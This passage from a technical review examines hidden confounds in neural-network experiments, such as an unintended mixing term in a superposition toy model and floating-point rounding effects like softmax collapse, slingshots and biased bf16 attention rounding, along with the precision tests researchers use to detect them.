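Replacing M with independent random numbers of standard deviation 0.02 restored the advantage. A random matrix that was also symmetric, like the original M, matched the original results almost exactly. This rules out explanations specific to the embedding, such as the subtle dependence between entries that come from the same 100 vectors.

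Bhagat and colleagues also varied the size of M, training networks at standard deviations from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose again. If the network had merely learned to tolerate M, the loss should have risen from the start.

The designers of the model had thought that the residual connection helped training without being the source of the low loss. If so, a good solution for clean labels exists, but training on clean labels fails to find it. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with M and then continuing on clean labels. The loss immediately jumped to the naive level and stayed there. The jump alone proves little, since weights tuned to M will give wrong answers once M is gone. But if the weights had also contained a way to compute 100 ReLUs, further training could have kept that part, repaired the rest and brought the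 loss back down.

The scale result also helps explain why the network did well at the chosen width. Braun and colleagues report that they chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive baseline there, while narrower embeddings did worse. At a width of 1,000, the entries of M have a standard deviation of 0.032, close to the most helpful value. At a width of 100, the standard deviation would be around 0.1, well above that value. Nobody had noticed M, and nothing suggests that anyone tuned the width to exploit it. Still, an experimenter who picks a setting because an effect appears there should check for the effect in neighbouring settings on both sides. A much wider embedding would have brought the rows closer to right angles and made M smaller. This should not have harmed the network's performance if it had been computing in superposition, but going by the scale experiment, its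 advantage would have dwindled away.

The suspicion about sparsity had a separate cause. Bhagat and colleagues found two kinds of solution. When each feature is active up to about 5% of the time, training finds the one that uses M. Above about 20%, it gives half of the features a neuron each and covers the others with a constant offset, which helps at that density. A hand-written network of this second kind did about as well as the trained ones, or better. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so their measurements covered both kinds of solution but looked like those of a single solution that sparsity barely affected.

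### Traces of the term in the weights

The weights support the same conclusion. Each neuron reads from one direction in the space of inputs and writes to one direction in the space of outputs. Bhagat and colleagues found that both lie mostly within the 50 directions along which M has positive eigenvalues. They also multiplied the input and output weights together, leaving out the ReLU, to see which directions passed through the network. About 50 did, with a sharp drop after that, and they were the top directions of M. This match is the evidence, because nothing in a task of computing 100 equally important ReLUs would have favoured those directions. The drop around 50 is inevitable, since 50 neurons can't transmit more than 50 independent directions.

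Finally, they built a network from M without any training. Because the trained input weights were almost all positive or zero, they used a semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix as a product of two smaller ones and forbids negative entries in one of them. They used the non-negative factor as the input weights and the other as the output weights. This network beat the naive loss over a range of sizes of M, although its loss was always higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse. So a network can get at least part of the advantage without being trained to compute a ReLU.

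The entries of M correlate strongly with those of the combined weight matrix, but Bhagat and colleagues could not explain exactly how one determines the other. They also did not work out the best non-superposition solution for noisy labels. They keep 0.0833 as a reference line, although it is the baseline only for clean labels. Their argument relies on the results without M, where the baseline does apply, so an incomplete account of how the network uses M does not weaken it.

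By then, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had already used the model as one of several tests with supposedly known answers for an improved version of the original method. It reported that the improved method recovered the true mechanisms in all of them. For this model, the "true" answer was 100 separately computed ReLUs, which was a mistaken account of what the network had learned, though the method may well have described the network's weights accurately.

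### Changing the loss instead

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried to repair the model. (Stefan Heimersheim also co-wrote both the paper that introduced the model and the one that undermined it.) They removed the residual connection, so that the labels are exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network on the average fourth power of the error (the L4 loss) instead of the average square.

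A small example shows why the fourth power matters. Suppose one neuron has to serve two features, only one of which is active at a time, with an input of 1. If the neuron computes the first feature exactly and ignores the second, the loss is 0 when the first is active and 1 when the second is. If it sends half of its value to both outputs, each case produces two errors of ½, whose fourth powers add up to 1/8. The total loss over the two cases is then 1/4 with sharing and 1 without. With squared errors, both totals would be 1.

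As expected, the full network learned only half of the features under squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well under the L4 loss. The squared-error result confirms that removing the residual connection does not produce superposition by itself. To measure the difference, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed each feature's squared error and divided the standard deviation of the 100 errors by their mean. A network that computes half of its features perfectly and ignores the other half should score 1, and the one trained on squared error scored 0.999. Networks trained with loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 scored between 0.028 and 0.046, with little variation across ten seeds.

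Uniform errors would be weak evidence on their own, because a network that did everything equally badly would also have them. This measure also uses only samples in which the feature is positive, so it misses any signal that leaks into the outputs of inactive features. The total L4 loss, which includes that leakage, was about 28 times higher for the naive solution than for the trained network.

The network uses a code in which each feature has a strong positive weight (about 0.34) to between five and seven of the 50 neurons and a slightly negative weight (about −0.02) to the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of strongly connected neurons the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to between ten and twelve codewords. When a feature is active, the neurons in its codeword activate, the ReLU removes the small negative values elsewhere, and the output weights reconstruct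 the feature from this pattern. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix.

They tested this account by moving the activations that one feature had produced onto the codeword neurons of another and checking which output was largest. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature's output was largest. They also built networks from scratch with only three adjustable numbers: the strong weight, the weak weight and the scale of the output weights.

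| Network | L4 loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random network | 56 |
| Half of the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| The same, with a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Random codewords and three numbers | 1.90 |
| Trained network's codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Evenly spread codewords with little overlap, and three numbers | 1.12 |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so it doesn't matter which codewords training found, as long as they are short, evenly distributed and overlap little.

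This is much stronger evidence than that from the original model. The labels are clean, the loss is far below that of every solution without sharing, and a network built by hand from the proposed mechanism performs almost as well as the trained one. The remaining gap of about 12% is only partly explained. Neurons that serve more features have lower strong weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in those weights. Yet when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights for a designed code in which every neuron serves the same number of features, the weights varied nearly as much. The network also computes its 100 functions imprecisely, with outputs that rise at a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking every output reduces the leakage into inactive ones. The errors were also evenly spread in a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but nobody has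 checked whether that network uses the same code.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks of several widths. It measures the interference from other features when a linear readout recovers one feature, as a multiple of the theoretical minimum. Networks trained under the L4 loss scored 1.0002, while those trained with squared error scored between 18.6 and 32.3. But sets of random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a score near 1 doesn't show that a network has learned a clever arrangement. This is consistent with the table above, where a designed code did as well as the learned one.

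Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim overstate the case when they write that until very recently there were no toy models in which training, rather than a human designer, produced computation in superposition. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues already came close, and Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute the logical AND of every pair among 100 inputs, a total of 4,950 functions. Every neuron in that network contributed to every output, unlike in the sparse codewords. Newgas also weighted the loss so that the rare cases in which both inputs are on counted as much as the common ones in which neither is. Like the choice of a fourth power, this was a deliberate decision about which errors matter. Both results show what networks learn under those objectives, but neither shows how often this kind of sharing arises under the losses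 that researchers use for ordinary models.

### Splitting an objective into terms

The analysis of the mixing matrix works for any toy network. The network's output is a fixed part plus a trainable part, and subtracting the fixed part from the target leaves what the trainable part is actually trained to produce. Fixed parts include frozen embeddings, residual connections and constant scaling factors. If the remainder contains a term that the task description doesn't mention, such as Mx here, that term may explain what the network seems to have achieved.

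The next step is to remove the unexpected term and retrain the network. Evaluating the existing network without the term is not enough, because its weights have adapted to the term and the loss will rise regardless. If the finding disappears after retraining, two further experiments help to narrow down the reason. One replaces the term with random numbers of the same size, and the other varies the term's size over a series of runs. The baseline needs recalculating each time the objective changes, since the same naive solution scores 0.0833 on clean labels and about 0.116 on noisy ones.

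Comparing the sizes of terms is no substitute for removing them. Braun and colleagues considered noise from the embedding, and chose a wide embedding partly for that reason. They found that errors in the outputs of inactive features came mainly from the neurons rather than the residual connection. This check was sensible, but it measured how much each part added to the output, so it could not show how much the neurons gained by fitting M.

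Penalties added to the loss need the same check. Many experimenters add one to keep weights small or activations sparse, and treat it as routine. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons responded to several unrelated features even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random initial weights had placed several features on the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise kept them there. A researcher who saw only the trained neurons could easily conclude that the network had too few of them. Retraining without the penalty, or without the noise, would test that conclusion.

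Removing an unintended term may take only one line of code. In the compressed computation model, it would be enough to make the rows of W_E exactly perpendicular, because W_E W_Eᵀ is then the identity and M is zero. This is possible because there are only 100 rows in 1,000 dimensions. Experimenters can also leave out the residual connection, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did. When they later restored the random embedding but not the residual connection, the network learned essentially the same code. The embedding had caused trouble only because the residual connection carried its imperfections into the labels.

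## Testing for rounding error by changing numerical precision

Rounding error does not appear in a network's equations, so splitting the objective into terms cannot reveal it. The experimenter has to change the arithmetic and train again. They first retrain with everything in fp64, including the weights, the loss and the optimiser's averages, and keep the seed, the data order and all other settings the same. If the pattern disappears, they train again in fp32 with only the suspected operation in fp64. If the pattern disappears again, that operation was responsible.

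In a classifier, the loss is the usual place to suspect rounding error. The logits must be converted to fp64 before they enter the loss function, because converting the finished loss cannot recover terms already lost to rounding in the sum. The gradient returns to fp32 when it re-enters the network, but this is harmless because fp32 can store very small numbers when they aren't added to much larger ones.

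A full rerun in fp64 is worth doing because the suspected source of the rounding error may be the wrong one. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network with plain gradient descent on 30% of the pairs mod 113. As the gradients shrank, a growing share of the updates became too small to change the weights. Computing only the loss in fp64 would not fix this.

Two runs at different precisions never match exactly, because a tiny difference in an early step can grow over thousands of later ones. The comparison should therefore use patterns across several seeds rather than individual weights. Agreement across seeds at a single precision can't rule out rounding error, because every seed uses the same arithmetic. For example, Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier with five seeds each and saw slingshots in all 20 runs, which they trace to rounding in the loss.

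### Softmax collapse

Take a three-class classifier with logits [18, 0, 0], where the first class is correct. Subtracting the largest logit gives [0, −18, −18], and the exponentials are 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. The two small terms add up to 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, about half the amount that must be added to 1 to change it in fp32.

| Quantity | Exact value | fp32 value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the exponentials | 1 + 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
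| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct class | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong class | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

The wrong classes keep their gradients because the computer calculates each one by dividing a small number by 1, without adding anything to it. Training keeps lowering the wrong logits but no longer raises the correct one. Barron and colleagues ran the same example, with every logit lowered by 9, through the standard functions for JAX, another machine-learning library. The loss and the correct class's gradient were both zero.

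The point at which this happens depends on the logit margin, which is how far the correct logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the others:

m = z_t − log Σⱼ≠ₜ e^(z_j)

In the example, m = 18 − ln 2 ≈ 17.3. After the subtraction, the sum of the exponentials is 1 + e^(−m). In a format with b significant bits, e^(−m) is lost to rounding once it is smaller than 2^(−b), so collapse begins at m = b ln 2, as Maaz derives.

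| Format | Significant bits | Margin at which collapse begins | Probability of the correct class at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In bf16, the cross-entropy loss can round to zero once the network gives the correct class a probability of about 99.6%. This is one reason to compute the loss in fp32 even when the rest of the network runs in bf16.

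Some papers put the fp32 threshold near 16. Liu and colleagues, for example, give 23 ln 2 (15.9) because they take 2⁻²³ as the limit for absorption instead of 2⁻²⁴. Between 15.9 and the 2⁻²⁴ threshold of 16.6, the gradient is wrong but not zero. With two classes and a margin of 16, the fp32 gradient is 6% too large. At 16.3 it is 43% too large, and at 17 it is zero.

Liu and colleagues also measure the distance to the highest wrong logit alone, a choice that matters more when there are many classes. With 97 classes and 96 equal wrong logits, that distance exceeds the margin by ln 96, or about 4.6. Collapse then requires a distance of about 21 if the computer adds the small terms together before adding the 1. If it starts from 1 and adds them one at a time, each can be rounded away separately once the distance reaches 16.6. Counting the training examples whose loss is exactly zero makes this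 calculation unnecessary.

### A test that missed the fault

In a forum discussion of Neel Nanda's grokking analysis, a reader doubted that such an error could occur, because the slope of log(1 + x) is close to 1 for every small x and automatic differentiation should therefore give the right answer in any format. A check at x = 10⁻⁸ showed no error. Someone replied that the error needs a large difference between logits, and suggested comparing [0, 15] with [0, 18]. The reader tried both, and the fp32 and fp64 gradients still agreed to seven decimal places.

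The logits were now large enough, but the reader had differentiated the sum of all the log-softmax outputs. The derivative of that sum with respect to logit k is 1 − Kq_k, where K is the number of classes. Here it is almost exactly 1 for the smaller logit and −1 for the larger, so an error of 10⁻⁸ is too small to notice. Differentiating only the larger logit's output revealed the error. For the logits [0, 17], the two derivatives were −4.14 × 10⁻⁸ and +4.14 × 10⁻⁸ in fp64, but −4.14 × 10⁻⁸ and 0 in fp32. For [0, 16], fp32 gave 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ for the second derivative, a difference that is easy to dismiss as ordinary rounding.

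A useful test therefore uses a margin beyond the threshold for the numerical format, differentiates the loss used in training, and compares the results as ratios.

An error of 4 × 10⁻⁸ can matter when Adam's epsilon is 10⁻⁸ because Adam divides a steady gradient by its own magnitude plus epsilon. A weight with a steady gradient of 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ therefore moves by 4.14/5.14 of a full step, or about 80%, so losing that gradient makes a large difference to the weight.

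### Why some networks memorise and never grok

Power and colleagues found that networks can grok without weight decay if the training set is large enough, but weight decay seemed essential with smaller training sets. Prieto and colleagues found that rounding error explains much of the boundary between these cases.

The main task was addition mod 113. The models were a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and a one-layer transformer with four attention heads. Each training step used the whole training set, without weight decay. The researchers also measured the share of training examples for which softmax had collapsed at each step.

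With training sets near the boundary, the fully connected network's test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in fp64 delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further, while fp16 brought the collapse forward and left accuracy lower. With only 40% of the pairs used for training, collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy, even in fp64. The result looks like a network that has memorised its training data and cannot learn the rule.

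The match across three formats is better evidence than a single comparison, but collapse could still accompany the halt without causing it. Prieto and colleagues therefore imitated collapse in a run that would normally generalise. They multiplied the correct class's logit by zero from step 6,000 on, and learning stopped. As they describe it, however, this intervention also changes the logit's value inside the loss, so it is cruder than real collapse. Keeping the value and blocking only the gradient would have been a cleaner test.

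They also repeated some runs with gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by the size of the gradient so that training would not stall. Collapse again stopped progress on test pairs, so this effect does not depend on Adam.

### StableMax

Since fp64 was not enough with 40% of the pairs, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. StableMax divides s(z_k) by the sum of s over all classes, where

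s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For the logits [18, 0, 0] this gives 19, 1 and 1, so the correct class gets a probability of 19/21, or about 0.90. All three terms are moderate in size, and none is lost to rounding when they are added.

With StableMax and no weight decay, the fully connected network generalised on three standard grokking tasks, including addition mod 113 when trained on 40% of the pairs. The addition network had stayed at chance with ordinary softmax. The weights grew substantially while test accuracy rose, which counts against explanations of grokking that require the weights to shrink. Networks that learned modular addition this way had output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, so that structure does not require weight decay either, although Prieto and colleagues call this evidence superficial.

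StableMax changes the objective as well as the arithmetic, which weakens it as a test for rounding error. As the margin grows, the gradient shrinks far more slowly under StableMax than under softmax, where it shrinks exponentially. Stronger gradients might help a network generalise even in exact arithmetic. Replacing the exponential with 1 + x + x²/2 also produced grokking, but this test has the same weakness. The corrected loss of Barron and colleagues is a more specific test because it keeps the softmax function and repairs its arithmetic.

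Barron and colleagues compared StableMax with the corrected softmax on addition mod 31, with weight decay. At three settings of Adam's epsilon, StableMax reached 95.6% to 97.3% test accuracy in fp32, and the corrected softmax reached at least 99%. StableMax did about as well in fp64 (95.6% to 97.4%), so its shortfall does not come from rounding. However, the shortfall is small relative to the variation between seeds, with three to five seeds per setting and standard deviations of two to five points for StableMax.

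Other remedies were less successful. Prieto and colleagues tried dividing the logits by 100,000, but this only postponed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, prevented collapse but kept the network from generalising fully.

### The perpendicular gradient

Prieto and colleagues also asked why the logits become so large. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. Going from [2, 0] to [4, 0], for example, reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. In a ReLU network with L layers and no offsets, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L, so enlarging the weights also lowers the loss. They call this naïve loss minimisation. After the network had fitted its training data, the updates to some output layers had a cosine similarity of up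 to 0.9 with the direction that scales up the weights.

Their optimiser, written ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ

With θ = (3, 4) and g = (−1, −1), the dot products are θ · g = −7 and θ · θ = 25. Subtracting the component of g along θ gives g⊥ = (−0.16, 0.12), which is at right angles to θ, so the update can turn the weight vector but cannot directly lengthen it.

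A transformer trained with ⊥Grad, this modified form of gradient descent, reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction mod 113 within 400 steps. Its training and test accuracy rose almost together, without the delay that defines grokking. On modular addition, models trained with ⊥Grad also generalised sooner than those trained with the best weight decay setting.

This is good evidence that growing logits delay generalisation. It is weaker evidence about rounding, because ⊥Grad limits the size of the weights, much as weight decay does, and would alter training in exact arithmetic too. Input format also affects the delay. When Prieto and colleagues encoded each number as a random list of 14 bits instead of giving it its own input, the training data became harder to memorise and the delay disappeared without weight decay.

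Neither remedy is a general improvement. On the image dataset ImageNet, accuracy was 69.3% with the ordinary loss, 69.0% with ⊥Grad and 65.9% with StableMax. On a language-modelling task, StableMax lowered the share of top-five predictions that included the right token from 60.5% to 51.9%.

### When fp64 gives an ambiguous answer

A pattern that persists in fp64 may still come from rounding, as the runs with 40% of the pairs show. Researchers should therefore count how many examples have a loss of exactly zero in the fp64 run. If the pattern appears in both formats but later in fp64, that is another sign that both are reaching a limit.

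An Adam epsilon that is too large can cause a failure that looks like collapse. Prieto and colleagues found that it can stop grokking before collapse begins. As the gradients become small compared with epsilon, the steps shrink and test accuracy levels off. A smaller epsilon would help, but higher precision would not.

Replacing a function can change more than its precision. When Prieto and colleagues rewrote PyTorch's log-softmax in a simple form, networks kept learning after the loss reached exactly zero and performed better than with the official version. They attribute this to how PyTorch derives gradients for functions without a hand-written backward pass. A precision test should therefore call the same function in both runs and change only the numerical format of its inputs.

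Higher precision can even strengthen a pattern, so a pattern's sensitivity to precision does not prove that rounding created it. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters and found that about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. The logits also grew abnormally large. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 with the loss computed in fp64 and 183 with the loss computed in fp32. Higher precision therefore increased the growth, although rounding had driven this kind of growth in their image classifiers. Their explanation is that the uneven frequency of words already drives logits upwards, and that rounding in the loss counteracts this.

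### A student that drifts from an identical teacher

The clearest control for rounding is to train a network whose weights should not change. Barron and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to 100% accuracy on addition mod 53, copied its weights into a student network, and trained the student to match the original's probabilities. The student already matched them perfectly, so the true gradient was zero and any change in its weights had to come from the floating-point arithmetic.

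The movement comes from the distillation error that also appeared in Maaz's tests, a mismatch between two ways of computing the same probabilities. Barron and colleagues call it softmax cancellation, and it also distorts gradients when the teacher and student differ slightly. For a teacher with logits [2, 1, 0] and a student about 10⁻⁷ away from it, the second entry of the standard fp32 gradient was almost three times too small and the third had the wrong sign.

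They ran 2,000 steps of Adam in each format.

| Format of the forward pass and loss | Leftover gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | about 10⁻³ | The student moved away from the teacher and lost test accuracy |
| fp32 | about 10⁻⁸ | The student's outputs diverged briefly, then settled at a small remaining difference |
| fp64 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | The weights did not change |

Such small errors matter because Adam can turn them into large steps. The learning rate was 0.002 and epsilon was 10⁻⁸, so a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves by half a full step. A gradient of 10⁻¹⁷ gives a step of about 2 × 10⁻¹². The weights were stored in fp32, where a step that small is lost to rounding for any weight larger than about 0.0001. In the fp64 run, rounding in the stored weights therefore hid the rounding error in the gradient. With a loss that computes the difference between the two networks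 directly, the student stayed where it was in all three formats.

A researcher who saw only the bf16 run might conclude that distillation reorganises a network even when there is nothing left to learn. Experimenters can use the same control in other experiments by starting training from a known exact solution and checking that the weights stay there.

### Rounding as a nonlinearity

Interpretability researchers often count a network's nonlinear neurons to work out what it could compute. A stack of layers with no activation function between them is equivalent to a single linear layer, at least on paper. Rounding breaks this rule. In fp32, numbers between 2²³ (8,388,608) and 2²⁴ are exactly 1 apart, so the function

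f(x) = (x + 8,388,608) − 8,388,608

returns 0 for x = 0.4 and 1 for x = 0.6. The formula is the identity, but the computer turns it into a staircase. Tom 7 (2023), in *GradIEEEnt half decent*, exploited such rounding to build nonlinear functions from linear operations. (Tom 7 is the pen name of Tom Murphy, who published the work at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer-science conference.) According to the blog post *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic*, the project included training a neural network whose activation function is mathematically linear.

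A related effect, underflow, occurs when numbers are too close to zero for the format. The smallest ordinary positive number in fp32 is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 10⁻³⁸, and many programs replace anything smaller in magnitude with zero. Call this number u. The exact sum of 2.5u, −1.6u and u is 1.9u. Adding the first two first gives 0.9u, which becomes zero, so the total is u. Adding the last two first gives −0.6u, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5u.

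OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, describes a network that used this effect to recognise handwritten digits. It had three linear layers and no activation functions, and the code divided the first layer's outputs by 2¹²⁵ to bring them into the range where underflow occurs. Ordinary training could not exploit the effect, because automatic differentiation treats each layer as exactly linear. Foerster instead used evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by changing the weights at random and measuring the results. The network reached 96.7% test accuracy, compared with 92% for a linear network trained the usual way.

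The comparison changed both the training method and the scale of the activations. A precision test would separate their effects without retraining, since underflow happens every time the network runs. Because fp64 can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸, loading the same weights in fp64 should make the network linear again and remove its advantage.

An ordinary toy network is unlikely to learn this trick by accident, because its activations are far from 10⁻³⁸ and its gradients are computed as if there were no rounding. The staircase example is more realistic, since it needs only a large offset added to a small signal. If a network seems to compute something its architecture cannot represent, evaluating it once in fp64 is a quick check for rounding error.

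### Biased rounding in attention

Rounding errors usually point in random directions and largely cancel over many steps. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) studies a case in which they did not. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 could train normally for several thousand steps in bf16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention, before the loss suddenly exploded. Qiu and Yao recorded the order of the data in one failing run, replayed it exactly, and changed one part of the computation at a time.

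| Change to the failing run | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once instead of in blocks | Fails |
| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | Fails |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute the attention output in fp32 | Stable |
| Compute it in fp32 for six outlying heads only | Stable |
| Compute only the product of attention weights and values in fp32 | Stable |

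The precision test is most useful in this form because each row narrows the search. The product in the last row is a weighted sum of value vectors. To compute the weights, an attention head scores every position it can attend to, subtracts the highest score from each and takes exponentials, so the top position gets a weight of exactly 1. The head then sums the weighted value vectors and normalises the result.

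The error arises when several positions tie for the highest score and their values are negative. Adding two negative numbers of similar size gives a number of larger magnitude, where bf16 numbers are spaced further apart, so the computer has to drop the last bit. If that bit is 1, the exact sum lies halfway between two bf16 numbers, and rounding should go either way equally often. But the running sum also contains small contributions from other positions, which push the rounding away from zero. In one example, −4.70399 became −4.71875, an error of almost half the spacing. If the dropped bit is 0, the error goes the other way but is much smaller, so on average the output is too negative.

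This bias enters the gradient of the head's query weights, which determine what each position looks for. Qiu and Yao write the error in that gradient as a sum over positions T:

α Σ_T e_T · (PK)[T]ᵀ X[T]

Here α is a constant, X[T] is the input at position T, and (PK)[T] is the average of the key vectors that the position attends to. The number e_T is the rounding error passed on from the attention output. Each term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. These matrices were very similar across positions and training steps, and the e_T added up to a positive number step after step. The errors therefore accumulated in almost the same direction until the weights and activations grew out of control.

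To test their explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the number the code subtracts from the scores whenever there is a tie, so that no weight equals exactly 1. This has no effect on the output in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 it removed the bias, and the model trained for 600,000 steps without failing. Because the change affects only rounding, the result is strong evidence for their explanation, although it covers only one failure in one family of models.

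Shortly before the explosion, a few heads in layer 2 had unusually large query weights, concentrated in a direction that many tokens shared. Biased rounding drove the growth along this direction, although the direction itself came from the network's own representations. Someone who inspected the layer at that point could have mistaken the large weights for specialisation.

### Precision errors that averages hide

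A precision comparison can also fail because the experimenter measures the wrong thing. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, using eleven combinations of number formats for the training. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits seemed harmless, because it changed the score on 113 standard classification tasks by less than the difference between seeds.

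Rare inputs gave a different result. In Gemma-2-2b, one of the models, activations at the start of each sequence are about 14 times larger than usual, and the autoencoders had not seen these positions in training. The low-precision autoencoder's reconstruction error at these positions was 23 times that of the full-precision autoencoder. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities chosen so that the average is correct, reduced it to about twice the full-precision error. With this method, small updates are no longer always lost.

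Another design learns a threshold for each feature. With the same settings, it used about 17 active features per token in full precision and about 70 with 8-bit averages. The difference did not show in the training loss, and a researcher could have mistaken it for a fact about the language model. In a shorter run, chanind-goodfire restored full precision only for the thresholds' averages, and the number of active features fell from 331 to 27, close to the 20 of a full-precision run. With 8-bit averages, the thresholds had moved about one-thirteenth as far per step. This result comes from a single seed, but the measured step sizes support it.

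## Finding the cause of loss spikes and sudden jumps

Rounding errors or an unstable optimiser can cause loss spikes late in training, so a jump in test accuracy soon after a spike does not by itself show that the network has left one solution and found a better one. Slingshots are the best-studied example. For about four years most researchers treated them as a property of the optimiser, until a precision test traced them to rounding in the loss. Other spikes persist at higher precision, because gradient descent and Adam can also become unstable in exact arithmetic.

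### Slingshots and grokking

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay. The network fitted its training pairs by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen pairs began to improve only after step 100,000. After fitting the training pairs, the network went through a repeating cycle. The norm of the output layer's weights grew quickly while the loss stayed near zero and the earlier layers' activations barely changed. Then the loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples, the activations changed rapidly and the norm levelled off.

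The same cycle appeared in fully connected, convolutional and even purely linear networks. It occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp (roughly Adam without momentum), but not with plain gradient descent or with Adagrad, which adds up squared gradients and never lets the total decay.

Thilak and colleagues proposed that the weights grow until the loss surface curves too sharply for the optimiser, which then moves them abruptly elsewhere. In support, they found that the curvature along the update direction peaked just as the weight norm levelled off, but they said they had no satisfactory theory.

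The evidence linking slingshots to grokking came largely from varying Adam's epsilon. The networks that grokked also had slingshots, and a network with epsilon raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ had neither after 500,000 steps. But a large epsilon can stall learning by itself, so the slingshots need not have caused the grokking. Thilak and colleagues also found that weight decay gave similar test accuracy much sooner without clear slingshots, so a network can grok without them.

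### How rounding makes the weights grow

Liu and colleagues start from softmax collapse, the rounding of the correct class's gradient to zero. The output layer has one row of weights wₖ for each class, and logit k is wₖ · h, where h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. The gradient for row k is

(qₖ − yₖ) h

where qₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ the target. In exact arithmetic these gradients cancel when added over all classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average row, w̄.

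After collapse only the wrong classes contribute, so the gradients add up to rh, where r is the total probability of the wrong classes. With K equally common classes and a learning rate η, each step then changes the average row by

Δw̄ = −(ηr/K) h̄

where h̄ is the average of h over the training examples. The error also reaches the activations. Their gradient is the sum of (qₖ − yₖ)wₖ, which now contains the term rw̄, so

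Δh̄ = −ηr w̄

Each average pushes the other in the direction opposite to its own. If w̄ = −h̄/√K, both equations multiply the two averages by 1 + ηr/√K at every step, so the averages grow exponentially while pointing in opposite directions. Every logit contains the product w̄ · h̄, so all the logits fall together, including the correct one, without changing the predictions.

Slingshots need an adaptive optimiser, probably because the averages grow too slowly without one. With ten classes, r = 10⁻⁷ and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent increases the averages by a fraction of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per step, so they take about 22 billion steps to double. Adam's effective learning rate can reach 0.001/10⁻⁸ = 100,000, which cuts the doubling time to about 220 steps. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of step size by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent, with a learning rate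 of 100,000, as soon as the loss reached exactly zero. The spike came at about the same point as it did under Adam, but training never recovered because plain gradient descent can't reduce its own step size.

The proof of exponential growth assumes that all examples of a class have nearly the same activations and that the classes are evenly arranged. It also applies only to gradient descent, not to Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately. If the gradients for four classes are −3, 1, 1 and 1, they sum to zero, but Adam's first step moves all four weights by the same amount, one up and three down, so their average changes. The average row can drift this way under Adam even in exact arithmetic, so the case for rounding as the cause depends on the experiments.

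### The returning gradient

Growth in a shared direction does not raise the loss by itself, but examples near the decision boundary have a larger r and move faster than the rest. The examples of each class spread out, and eventually one example's margin falls back below the collapse threshold. Its correct-class gradient, which had been zero, suddenly becomes nonzero again.

By then Adam's running averages are tiny. Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step for a single weight, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The gradient is 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ when it returns:

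m = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

step = 0.001 × 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

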